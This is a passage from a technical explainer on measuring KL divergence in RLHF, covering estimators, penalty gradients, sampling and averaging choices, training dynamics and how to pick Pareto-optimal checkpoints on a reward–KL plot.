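
This experiment applied k3 to whole responses. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) describes how training software usually applies it to each token and adds up the results. The per-token version should be much more reliable, because the KL at a single token is usually a small fraction of a nat, where k3 works well. In the toy example, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.62 to 0.46. For measuring a finished checkpoint, though, the Rao–Blackwellized estimator is better. It had about half the variance of k1 in the GPT-2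 experiment, so it needs about half as many responses for the same precision. Plain k1 is also adequate with a few thousand responses.

### Measuring KL and penalizing it

During training, the KL estimate also serves as a penalty, and an estimator that measures KL correctly may still give the wrong gradient, which is how KL changes as the policy's weights change. The weights affect both how often the policy gives each response and its log ratio. If software puts a KL estimate directly into the loss, which training minimizes, automatic differentiation treats the sampled responses as fixed and leaves out the effect on how often they occur.

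Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what each estimator does when it is part of the loss. The gradient of k1 averages zero, because raising the probability of some responses must lower that of others by the same total. The penalty therefore adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. k3 gives the gradient of the KL in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$. k2, which is half the squared log ratio, has the correct gradient but measures KL poorly. In Schulman's Gaussian example, it was 25% too high at 0.5 nats, and at 10 nats it would average 60.

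One can also subtract β times the log ratio from each response's reward and treat the result as an ordinary score. With k1, this gives the correct gradient if the responses come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues tested both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems.

| Estimator | As a measurement | As part of the reward | As part of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
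| k1 | Unbiased | Correct gradient; stable training | Gradient averages zero; many unstable runs |
| k3 | Unbiased | Wrong gradient; training collapsed | Gradient of the opposite KL at each token; stable training |
| k2 | Biased | Not tested | Correct gradient for a single draw |

The popular GRPO algorithm uses k3 in the loss. In Shah's tests with β = 0.05, using k1 in the reward instead improved Qwen's results by an average of 6% on maths and 19% on science questions, and Llama's by 16% and 4%. These comparisons held β fixed, but the two penalties restrain different quantities, so part of the difference may come from how strongly each constrained the policy.

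The choice of penalty also affects where a run can end on the reward–KL plot. Tang and Munos show that with k3 in the loss, training converges to a different policy from the exponentially tilted one. Such a run ends below the ideal frontier even if the optimizer works perfectly, though the gap in reward can be small. For the toy policy with three responses and a KL of 0.27 nats, the average reward would be 2.29 instead of 2.30.

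In a multi-token response, an early token changes the prefixes that later tokens are conditioned on, which affects the KL at those later tokens. A gradient that is correct at each token separately leaves out this effect. Amini and colleagues derived a Rao–Blackwellized gradient that includes it, and the policies they trained with this gradient appeared more often on the measured frontier.

Some developers now explicitly use one estimator for the KL's value and another for its gradient. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), for example, combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. A faulty penalty can also show up in the training log. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which concerns models that do not generate text strictly from left to right, putting k1 in the loss sent the estimated KL far below zero, although the true KL cannot be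 negative. A checkpoint from such a run still has a well-defined KL, which a developer can measure afterwards with a sound estimator.

### KL per response or per token

The choice of unit can change a checkpoint's measured KL more than any estimator error. A KL of 0.02 nats per token is 4 nats for a 200-token response and 16 nats for an 800-token one. If a policy learns to write longer answers while its average KL per token stays the same, the checkpoint moves right on a per-response axis but not on a per-token axis. The square-root formula for the ideal frontier uses KL per response, so per-token values can't be plugged into it.

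There are also two ways to average KL per token. Suppose one response has 100 tokens, another has 900, and each has a total log ratio of 5 nats. Dividing the combined 10 nats by all 1,000 tokens gives 0.010 nats per token. Averaging within each response first gives 0.050 and 0.0056, and their mean is 0.028, almost three times as large.

### Direction and reference model

For the two-word film example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ is 0.41 nats and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$ is 0.49. Researchers use both directions. Lambert describes a study of forgetting, *RL's Razor*, that puts the original model first, so its KL values shouldn't be plotted on the same axis as those from the RLHF objective.

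Papers also disagree about which direction of KL is "reverse", so it is clearer to write out the formula. Lambert and Shah's group use the word for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, while Tang and Munos use it for the opposite direction.

The choice of reference model matters most when training has several stages. In the first section's three-response example, the reference model's probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the toy policy's are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Suppose a second stage of training starts from the toy policy and ends at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The KL is 0.27 nats for the first stage and 0.09 for the second, which add up to 0.36, but the final policy's KL from the original reference model is 0.63. A developer therefore can't recover the total drift from the KLs of the separate stages. Some training methods also periodically replace the reference model with a more recent policy,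 which returns the logged KL to zero even though the policy is still far from the original model.

### Sampling settings and clipping

Temperature and truncation change the distribution that a model samples from. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens more likely, and truncation removes unlikely tokens. According to PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 is unbiased only if the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose log-probabilities go into the formula. The same condition applies to k1.

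Suppose a developer samples from the film policy at temperature zero, which always picks the most likely word, but scores the responses with the temperature-1 probabilities. Every sample is "very good", so k1 gives 0.88 nats. The policy's KL is 0.41 at temperature 1 and log(1/0.30), or 1.20, at temperature zero, so the estimate matches neither. A developer should decide which of these two policies the plot describes and use its probabilities for both sampling and scoring.

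Truncation has a similar effect. If the sampler drops every word with a probability below 15% under the policy, "very bad" disappears and the true KL rises from 0.41 to 0.64. Truncating the reference model can make the KL infinite, because the policy may produce a response that the truncated reference model cannot.

Developers sometimes clip the log ratios, replacing any value above a threshold τ with τ and any below −τ with −τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) shows that a lower threshold reduces sampling noise but introduces an error that more samples cannot remove. If the log ratios are Gaussian with a mean of 10 nats and a standard deviation of 4.5, clipping at 10 produces an estimate of about 8.2 however many responses the developer samples. Clipping mostly affects the responses that have drifted furthest, so it can make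 a high-KL checkpoint look closer to the reference model than it is.

### Prompts and training logs

A checkpoint's KL differs from prompt to prompt, so its average depends on the mix of prompts. If the KL is 2 nats on factual questions and 14 on story requests, the average is 8 nats with an equal mix and 3.2 with 90% factual questions.

Tang and colleagues show that extra responses per prompt can't make up for having too few prompts. Suppose the KL has a standard deviation of 5 nats across prompts, and the log ratio has a standard deviation of 3.6 nats across responses to the same prompt. Sampling 80 responses to each of 50 prompts gives a standard error of 0.71 nats. Sampling one response to each of 4,000 prompts takes about the same compute and reduces the error to 0.10 nats. The ± values in Amini's results cover only variation between responses, because the 512 prompts stayed fixed.

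The KL in a training log may differ from the checkpoint's KL on new prompts. Training batches are small. With the same 3.6 nats of variation between responses, the mean KL of a 64-response batch has a standard error of 0.45 nats, before counting differences between prompts. The policy may also have drifted further on the prompts it trained on. If it has moved 12 nats on those and 9 on held-out prompts, plotting one method from its logs and another from a held-out evaluation could make identical policies appear 3 nats apart.

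The KL in a training log can also be out of date, because PPO usually makes several updates with responses from a slightly older version of the policy. Amini and colleagues point out that the usual estimate in open-source PPO libraries then uses the older policy's log ratios, so on average it is lower than the current policy's KL by the KL between the current and older versions. If the current policy is 10 nats from the reference model and 0.05 nats from the older version, the estimate averages 9.95 nats. This error is minor when updates are small, but it grows when training reuses old responses for longer.

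### What a report should state

A KL measurement can be described in a few lines, as in this example: "$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ in nats, where the reference is the SFT model that training started from. We summed over tokens and averaged over 1,000 held-out prompts from the training distribution, with four responses to each. We sampled and scored at temperature 1, without truncation, up to 512 tokens. We used the Rao–Blackwellized estimator without clipping. The standard error, calculated across prompts, is 0.1." The error has to be calculated across prompts because four responses to one prompt tell us little about how the policy behaves on others. The description should also include the average response length, which helps explain a change in KL per response.

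Readers can correct for some differences between reported KL values themselves. They can convert bits to nats, or multiply a KL averaged over all tokens by the mean response length to get the KL per response. If the values differ in KL direction, clipping or prompts, no such conversion exists, and someone has to measure the checkpoints again, ideally with the same script, prompts and sampling settings for all of them. If two policies started from different SFT models, their KL values will still be measured from different models unless the researcher chooses one reference model for both.

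## How do reward and KL move during a real training run?

Joining a run's checkpoints in training order gives a path on the reward–KL plot. The path starts at the reference model and usually goes up and to the right, steeply at first and then more gently. The ideal frontier has a similar shape, but the policies the optimizer reaches may not have the highest reward possible at their KL.

### Reward and the square root of KL

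In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic's researchers plotted reward against √KL for seven policies with 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They found that reward rose roughly in proportion to √KL for much of training, so a run that had gained 1 unit of reward at 4 nats would have gained about 2 at 16 nats. When they used the same reward model to train and score all the policies, the plotted lines were also roughly parallel. They suggested that a small model's run could therefore help predict a larger model's reward.

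They explain the pattern by treating training as a small change to the initial policy. Suppose training moves the weights a distance $s$ in a fixed direction. The initial model was not optimized for this reward, so the reward usually changes in proportion to $s$. KL is zero at the start and can't go below zero, so it has no term proportional to $s$ and begins with $s^2$:

$$\text{gain} \approx a s, \qquad \mathrm{KL} \approx b s^2, \qquad \text{so} \quad \text{gain} \approx \frac{a}{\sqrt{b}}\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

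The direction determines $a$ and $b$. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) approximates the KL for any small weight change $\delta$ as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top} F \delta$, where the Fisher information matrix $F$ describes how strongly each change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. The natural gradient is the direction that gains the most reward for a given small KL. Ordinary optimizers don't follow it exactly, so a run can trace a straight line with a lower slope than the ideal frontier.

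The three-response example from the first section shows the pattern. Responses A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 2 and 3, and training moves probability from A to C.

| Probability moved | Reward gain | KL (nats) | Gain / √KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 1.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.032 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.124 | 1.14 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.275 | 1.14 |
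| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.877 | 1.07 |

The lines can stay straight even where the small-change approximation fails, so they are not a reliable sign that most of RLHF training stays where it holds, which is how the Anthropic group read them. In the last row of the table, the policy never gives response A, which the reference model gave half the time, yet the ratio is almost the same as in the first row. With a Gaussian reward, the ideal frontier is exactly linear in √KL at any distance. For the same reason, the end of the straight section would not reliably mark the point the group tentatively proposed, where a model stops concentrating on existing behaviours and starts learning new ones.

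They also guessed that the line might be an upper bound on the reward that reinforcement learning can reach at each KL. Sub-Gaussian rewards have a bound of this shape, $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, but a particular run's line can lie well below it. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n needed far less KL than PPO for the same amount of optimization. Other training methods can also beat a standard run at the same KL (see the examples later in this section).

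The line is also only approximate. In Gao's experiments, the proxy reward curve bent at low KL before growing roughly linearly in √KL, and a straight-line fit predicted rewards at higher KL poorly. Some of Anthropic's runs became unstable and the researchers stopped them early, so the plots don't show how reward and KL would have changed afterward.

### KL grows slowly, then quickly

Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps. The small-change approximation predicts this growth if successive updates move the weights by similar amounts in the same direction. If the updates pointed in random directions, the weights' distance from their starting point would grow only with the square root of the number of steps, and KL would grow in proportion to the number of steps.

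When KL grows quadratically with training steps, checkpoints saved at equal intervals are evenly spaced in √KL but increasingly far apart in KL. If KL is 1 nat after 100 steps, it will be about 4 after 200, 9 after 300 and 16 after 400. A developer who wants even coverage in KL has to save more often later in the run.

With stronger penalties, KL levelled off in Gao's runs. A simplified model of training reproduces both patterns. Suppose each update changes the log-probability of every response by a small step size η times its penalized reward, $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. A policy that starts at the reference model then always has the tilted form, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r}$. Each step raises λ by $\eta(1 - \beta\lambda)$, which gives, after $t$ small steps,

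$$\lambda \approx \frac{1 - e^{-\eta\beta t}}{\beta}$$

Without a penalty, λ is $\eta t$. With a penalty, λ approaches $1/\beta$, where the reward from a further step no longer exceeds the added penalty. For a Gaussian reward, the KL is $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$, so with σ = 1 and η = 0.01 it grows as follows.

| Steps | KL, no penalty | KL, β = 0.1 | KL, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.31 |
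| 200 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 |
| 400 | 8.0 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Limit | None | 50 | 2.0 |

A weaker penalty allows more drift, but the KL takes longer to reach its final value. Reaching 90% of the final KL takes about $3/(\eta\beta)$ steps, or 600 for a β of 0.5 and 3,000 for a β of 0.1.

The KL reached after a given number of steps also depends on the optimizer and the size of the policy. Gao and colleagues note that PPO's limit on the size of each update indirectly slows drift from the initial model. Their 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL than their 1.2-billion-parameter one after the same number of steps.

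### Hook-shaped paths and stopping rules

KL can fall during a real training run, although it never does in the simplified model. Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Standard PPO followed a hook-shaped path on their reward–KL plot, as KL rose too far and then fell as training converged. They also tested a variant that gives each token part of the reward, according to the reward model's attention to that token. With this variant, reward and KL rose more steadily, and reward was higher than standard PPO's at almost every KL.

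A KL penalty that rises too late could cause a hook. Chan and colleagues gave every method the same KL target, and software often enforces a target by raising β when KL is too high and lowering it when KL is too low. If β can change by at most 2% per update, doubling it takes about 35 updates, and the policy may keep drifting in the meantime.

Chan and colleagues warn that hooks may cause early stopping to trigger too soon. Suppose a rule stops training when KL first reaches a target of 10 nats. A run reaches the target at step 400 with a reward gain of 2, and if allowed to continue, it would overshoot to 14 nats and return to 10 at step 900 with a gain of 3. The rule would keep the checkpoint from step 400, although the one from step 900 would have more reward at the same KL. A developer can instead let the run continue past the target and choose among the saved checkpoints, or stop only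 once KL has stayed near the target for some time.

### Ways to get several points

One finished policy gives only one point, so drawing a frontier takes more checkpoints, more runs or some way of constructing intermediate policies. These approaches differ in how much compute they need and in whether each point comes from a policy whose training has settled or one that was still changing.

| Source of points | What each point is | Cost of another point |
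|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one run | A moment in transit | One evaluation |
| Sweep over β | An end state, if KL has levelled off | One training run |
| Sweep over target KL | An end state, if KL has settled at the target | One training run |
| Mixing output probabilities with the reference model | An estimated end state for another β | One evaluation, using two models |
| Interpolating weights with the reference model | A constructed policy that training may never have visited | One evaluation |

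Tracing the reward-KL curve with checkpoints from one run takes the least compute, and developers commonly use early stopping to choose among those checkpoints. However, the checkpoints share one random seed, so an unlucky run affects the whole curve.

Sweeps over β often mix runs that have converged with runs that are still moving, because every run usually has the same training budget. In the simplified model, after 1,000 steps the run with β = 0.5 has settled at 2 nats, but the run with β = 0.1 has reached only 20 of its eventual 50 nats. The slope of the frontier at 20 nats is about 0.16 rather than 0.1, so β does not equal the reward gained per additional nat at that point.

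Training noise can also obscure how reward changes with KL. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, compared PPO with a new algorithm by varying β and plotting each run's final reward and KL on held-out prompts. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on summarisation and dialogue, with a standard budget of 75,000 responses per run. Reward didn't rise consistently with KL, even after they smoothed the curves, and they attribute this to noise in training. Each run took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, which limited how many repeats they could do.

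A sweep over target KL lets the developer choose where the points fall on the horizontal axis. Holding KL near a target, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes as common practice, also reduces the differences in final KL that Ziegler's group found between random seeds. If training converges, the best policy at a given target is the same tilted policy that a β sweep would reach at that KL. A run that stops as soon as it reaches the target instead gives a point for a policy that has not yet converged.

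All the points also need the same KL measure on the horizontal axis. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) reports a better frontier from a β sweep of its method, DAR, on three datasets. DAR's penalty combines KL from the initial model with KL from the current policy during training, and the plot shows this combined KL for DAR. If the two KLs are averaged with equal weight, a policy 10 nats from the initial model and 0.1 nats from the current policy has a combined KL of about 5 nats, half its drift from the initial model. The comparison would be clearer if every method's KL were measured from the initial model.

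### Mixing the outputs of two models

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) avoids retraining for each β. If a policy is optimal for some β, its ratio to the reference model is proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$. Raising that ratio to the power λ gives $e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, which is the ratio for a penalty of β/λ:

$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\left[\frac{\pi_{\beta}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]^{\lambda}$$

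The mixing strength λ is 0 for the reference model and 1 for the trained policy, and values above 1 extrapolate past the trained policy. For the toy policy with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, setting λ to 0.5 gives 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. The reward gain falls from 0.6 to 0.3 and the KL from 0.27 to 0.07 nats, so half the gain remains with about a quarter of the KL.

Applying the formula to whole responses would require summing over every possible response, so in practice the software mixes the two models' logits, the scores that determine next-token probabilities, at each token. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) also uses this token-by-token mixture, with λ setting the strength during generation. The result is approximate because rescaling the probabilities at each token differs from rescaling them once for the whole response. In the earlier "very good" example, an equal mixture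 gives that response a probability of 52.4% token by token and 52.1% with the exact formula. The error could be larger over hundreds of tokens.

The formula also assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped early, the mixture still strengthens or weakens the changes training made, but those changes may not correspond to the reward. A developer should therefore measure the reward and KL of each mixture rather than assume it lies on the ideal frontier.

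*LAPO* (2026) moves the mixing into training. It averages the policy's logits with the reference model's, generates responses from the mixture, and drops the KL penalty. A fixed mixing weight then plays a role similar to β's. The mixture and the trained network are different policies, so a plot needs a label identifying which one it shows.

### Averaging weights

Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024), in *WARP*, combine the models' weights instead of their outputs. Starting from a trained policy, they move toward the SFT model along a straight line:

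$$\theta_{\eta} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\mathrm{SFT}} + \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{trained}}$$

Here η is a position on that line instead of a step size. At η = 1 the model has high reward and high KL, and at η = 0 it is the SFT model. Interpolation relies on the observation that models fine-tuned from the same starting point often perform well along the line between them. If the small-change approximation holds, halving η halves the reward gain and divides the KL by four. The interpolated policies then form a straight line on a plot of reward against √KL. Wherever the original run's checkpoints fall below that line, the interpolated policies have higher reward at the same KL.

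WARP first merges several policies from independent runs, which can help because some drift is specific to each run. If half of each run's KL came from changes that don't affect the reward and are unrelated between runs, averaging four policies' weights would keep the reward gain but reduce KL to 62.5% of its original value. Extending the averaged change until KL returned to its original level would raise the reward gain by about 26%. Ramé and colleagues use spherical interpolation, which is designed to combine the directions of the changes without shrinking them as a plain average would. They report that one round of WARP on Gemma 7B gave a better frontier than the path of an ordinary training run. Each round requires several reinforcement-learning runs, so WARP uses much more compute than an ordinary run.

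During training, WARP also changes the penalty to measure KL from a moving average of the policy's own weights, which moves 1% of the way toward the current policy at each step. In the simplified model, this slows the drift but never stops it, because the average follows the policy. The policy is therefore still drifting at each checkpoint, even if the KL in the penalty has levelled off, and the plot needs a separate measurement of KL from the SFT model.

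Another approach periodically resets the policy to its moving average, then resets the average to the initial model. KL can drop at each reset, so the path has jumps. An interpolated policy can also be the starting point for another round of training, as in WARP and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). According to the 2025 paper, continuing directly from the latest policy can leave its responses too uniform for further optimization, and may preserve bad behaviour that later rounds can't undo.

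### Does a KL penalty improve the frontier?

A penalized run settles at a lower KL, but an unpenalized run also passes through low KL values. The penalty improves the frontier only if the penalized run's policies have more reward than the unpenalized run's checkpoints at the same KL. In the simplified model they don't, because every run passes through the same tilted policies, and β affects only how quickly the run moves through them and where it stops.

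Gao and colleagues tested several KL penalties with a policy and a proxy reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. At a given KL, gold reward was the same whatever the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. But penalized runs had a higher proxy reward at the same KL, and so a larger gap between proxy and gold reward. A plot of proxy reward against KL would therefore have shown a better frontier for these runs, even though gold reward had not improved. Gao and colleagues set the penalty to zero in their other reinforcement-learning experiments, but cautioned that their finding about the penalty could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

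The higher proxy reward departs from the simplified model. One plausible explanation is that a penalized run spends longer near a given KL, which gives the optimizer time to replace drift that earned no reward with drift that did. The hook in Chan's experiment is consistent with this, since an unpenalized run stopped while KL was still rising would miss any improvement made as KL fell back. But Chan's experiment measured only the reward used in training, so it doesn't contradict Gao's finding about gold reward.

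*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) gives some evidence that a KL penalty and early stopping can have different effects, though in supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. It finds that early stopping is unlikely to fully prevent harmful changes in a model's behaviour, because the model can already have drifted substantially by the time it has learned the task. Adding a KL penalty generally reduced this drift in both model families tested, and a larger β reduced it more. The penalty pulled behaviour back toward the original model whether the change was harmful or beneficial. Less drift would be a better trade-off only if the penalized models learned the task equally well.

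A direct test for RLHF would compare closely spaced checkpoints from unpenalized runs with the final policies from runs at several values of β, using several seeds per setting and scoring every policy on gold reward. If both sets of points fell on the same curve, a few unpenalized runs could replace the β sweep. If the penalized policies had higher gold reward at the same KL, the penalty would be worth keeping even for developers who plan to stop early.

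## Which checkpoints are Pareto optimal, and which one should be chosen?

A few training runs can leave a developer with dozens of saved checkpoints, each with a measured reward and KL. The developer can find the Pareto optimal ones mechanically from these measurements, but choosing among them requires deciding how much extra reward justifies an extra nat of drift.

### Sort by KL, then scan

The procedure has three steps:

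1. Sort the checkpoints by KL, lowest first.
2. Go through the list in order, keeping track of the highest reward so far.
3. Keep a checkpoint if its reward exceeds every reward before it. Otherwise discard it.

One pass through the list is enough because only a checkpoint with the same or lower KL can dominate another, and all of those come earlier. Here is the scan on eight invented checkpoints, where A is the reference model.

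| Checkpoint | KL (nats) | Reward | Highest reward before it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | None | Keep |
| B | 2 | 0.60 | 0 | Keep |
| C | 4 | 0.95 | 0.60 | Keep |
| D | 5 | 0.90 | 0.95 | Discard (C dominates it) |
| E | 7 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Keep |
| F | 9 | 1.35 | 1.05 | Keep |
| G | 10 | 1.30 | 1.35 | Discard (F dominates it) |
| H | 14 | 1.40 | 1.35 | Keep |

Six of the eight checkpoints are Pareto optimal. The scan does not account for noise, which could easily reverse a gap as small as the 0.05 between C and D.

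If two checkpoints have the same KL, the one with the higher reward should come first in the list, so that the scan discards the other. If they have the same reward but different KLs, the scan discards the one with the higher KL, because its reward doesn't exceed the highest so far. If two Pareto optimal checkpoints match on both, the scan keeps only one, even though neither dominates the other. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) calls a set with one copy of each such point a Pareto coverage set. The frontier looks the same either way, but a developer may want to keep both checkpoints, since they could behave differently.

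Definitions of dominance also vary between papers. *Towards Pareto-Efficient RLHF* (Lee and Lim, 2024) does not require a dominating policy to be strictly better on either axis, so two policies with identical averages would dominate each other and neither would be Pareto optimal. It also replaces KL with the average probability that the reference model gives to the policy's responses, so its frontier is not a reward–KL frontier and can favour different policies. In the first section's three-response example, the reference model averages 0.38 on this measure, with a KL of zero. A policy that always gives the most likely response averages 0.50, even though its KL is 0.69 nats.

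### Being Pareto optimal is weak praise

The reference model is always Pareto optimal, and so is the checkpoint with the highest reward, however large its KL. H has only 0.05 more reward than F and 5 nats more KL, but it would still be Pareto optimal if its KL were 500 nats. If reward rises at every step of a run, all the run's checkpoints are Pareto optimal within that run, even if the run was very inefficient.

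A small tolerance can remove checkpoints like H from the frontier. The 2014 survey describes approximate frontiers, which treat a policy as redundant if another is at most a set amount worse on every objective. With a tolerance of 0.05 in reward and none in KL, F makes H redundant, and the other five checkpoints stay on the frontier.

Whether a checkpoint is Pareto optimal also depends on which other checkpoints are in the set. If the developer had not saved C, D would be Pareto optimal. A new checkpoint with a KL of 3.5 nats and a reward of 1.10 would remove both C and E from the frontier. Many of the PPO checkpoints in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* would be Pareto optimal if compared only with each other, but best-of-n would dominate them.

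Counting each method's points on a shared frontier has a similar weakness, because the count also depends on how many models each method contributed. Amini and colleagues pooled models trained with two estimators of the KL gradient and found that 76% of the points on the combined frontier came from their Rao–Blackwellized estimator. This fits their claim that the estimator helps. But if two methods followed exactly the same rising curve and one had three times as many checkpoints, that method would supply 75% of the frontier.

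A smooth curve fitted to the checkpoints summarises the trend, but it is not a frontier either, because a developer can only deploy a real checkpoint. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* draws each method's frontier by fitting a quadratic to the points from that method's β sweep. A quadratic fitted to the eight checkpoints above peaks at a reward of 1.40 at about 12 nats, where there is no checkpoint, and then falls. At 7 nats, the curve gives a reward of 1.16, but E's actual reward there is 1.05.

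### The upper hull

If β is positive, choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward − β KL always gives a Pareto optimal one, because any checkpoint that dominated it would score higher. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* proves this for weighted sums in general. The converse is false, and E is a counterexample.

| Checkpoint | Reward − 0.1 KL | Reward − 0.05 KL | Values of β for which it wins |
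|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Above 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.175 to 0.30 |
| C | **0.55** | 0.75 | 0.08 to 0.175 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.65 | None |
| E | 0.35 | 0.70 | None |
| F | 0.45 | **0.90** | 0.01 to 0.08 |
| G | 0.30 | 0.80 | None |
| H | 0 | 0.70 | Below 0.01 |

C is the best choice when β is 0.1, and F is the best when β is 0.05. E beats C only if β is below 0.033, because E's reward is only 0.10 higher for 3 more nats. E beats F only if β is above 0.15, because F's reward is 0.30 higher for only 2 more nats. No β meets both conditions, so E is never the best choice.

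At 7 nats, the straight line from C to F is at a reward of 1.19, and E is 0.14 below it. The checkpoints that are the best choice for some β are the corners of the upper hull, which is shaped like a string stretched over the points from above. Here the corners are A, B, C, F and H. The slopes of the segments between them are 0.30, 0.175, 0.08 and 0.01, and the best choice changes at these values of β.

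A finer sweep over β doesn't help, because a weighted sum misses points like E however small the steps between weights, as de Weck and Willcox point out in lecture notes for an MIT engineering course. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) reports the same failure in Deep-Sea Treasure, a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. On a version with a dented frontier, agents trained on weighted sums didn't find the solutions in the dent.

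The agents did better with Chebyshev scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point, though they still missed part of the frontier. This rule can select E. If the ideal point is zero KL and a reward of 1.40, and each nat of KL counts as 0.05 units of reward, E has a shortfall of 0.35 on both KL and reward. The larger shortfall is 0.45 for both C and F and higher for the rest, so the rule selects E, whereas the weighted sum with the same exchange rate selected F.

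The ideal frontier is concave, so the dent at E reflects which policies the developer happened to train and save, and a better policy at 7 nats must exist. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) gives a related result for problems with several ordinary rewards. If policies can choose at random, the set of achievable average rewards is convex, and maximizing weighted sums of the rewards can reach every Pareto optimal policy.

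### Mixing two checkpoints

The developer can build that better policy without more training by sampling each response from F with probability α and from C otherwise. The average reward of this mixture is exactly (1 − α) × 0.95 + α × 1.35. With α = 0.6 it is 1.19, the same as the line at 7 nats.

The mixture's KL is at most the matching average of the two KLs, because KL is convex in the policy. To prove it, write $\pi_M = (1-\alpha)\pi_C + \alpha\pi_F$ for the mixture and split the log ratio for C:

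$$\log\frac{\pi_C}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \log\frac{\pi_C}{\pi_M} + \log\frac{\pi_M}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Do the same for F. Averaging each equation over its own policy's responses, then combining the two with weights 1 − α and α, gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_C \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_F \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_M \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \underbrace{(1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_C \| \pi_M) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_F \| \pi_M)}_{\text{saving}}$$

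KL is never negative, so the saving can't be either. The mixture therefore lies on the line from C to F or to the left of it, where KL is lower for the same reward.

The saving also has a maximum. The mixture gives every response at least 1 − α times the probability that C gives it, so $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_C \| \pi_M)$ is at most $\log(1/(1-\alpha))$. By the same argument, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_F \| \pi_M)$ is at most $\log(1/\alpha)$. The saving is then at most

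$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{1}{1-\alpha} + \alpha\log\frac{1}{\alpha} \;\le\; \log 2 \approx 0.69 \text{ nats}$$

The reduction in KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and it reaches log 2 only for an equal mixture of policies that never give the same response. At α = 0.6 the reduction is at most 0.67 nats, so the mixture's KL is between 6.33 and 7 nats. The mixture dominates E anywhere in that range.

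The three-response example shows the size of the effect. The reference model averages a reward of 1.7, and a policy that always gives the best response gets a reward of 3 at a KL of 1.61 nats. An equal mixture of the two averages 2.35. A straight line between them would give a KL of 0.80 nats at that reward, but the mixture's KL is only 0.38. The best possible reward at 0.38 nats is 2.41, so the mixture falls just short of the ideal frontier.

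Work on other problems uses the same argument. The 2014 survey concludes that, when mixtures are allowed and every objective is an average reward, a developer needs to keep only the corners of the hull, and that the two policies being mixed should be neighbours on it. A and H are not neighbours, and a mixture of them has a reward of about 0.70 at 7 nats, far below the line from C to F. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) proves a version in which one axis is a convex measure of unfairness, which behaves as KL does here.

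Using a mixture means running two models, and the same user may get noticeably different answers to the same prompt. According to the survey, choosing at random can be unethical, for instance in medical treatment. Assigning each prompt permanently to one model would make the answers more consistent, but the average KL would then be exactly on the line, with no reduction. Mixing logits or averaging weights can do better than flipping a coin between models, but neither is guaranteed to do at least as well as the line. A developer who never deploys a mixture can still use the hull to test checkpoints, since a coin flip between two other checkpoints would do better than any checkpoint below the hull.

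### Rules for choosing one checkpoint

**A fixed β** suits a developer who can say how much reward a nat of KL divergence is worth. A rough value is enough here, because checkpoint C scores highest for any β from 0.08 to 0.175. The value can differ from the β used in training, which may have been chosen to keep the optimizer stable, but it has to be in the units of the reward on the plot.

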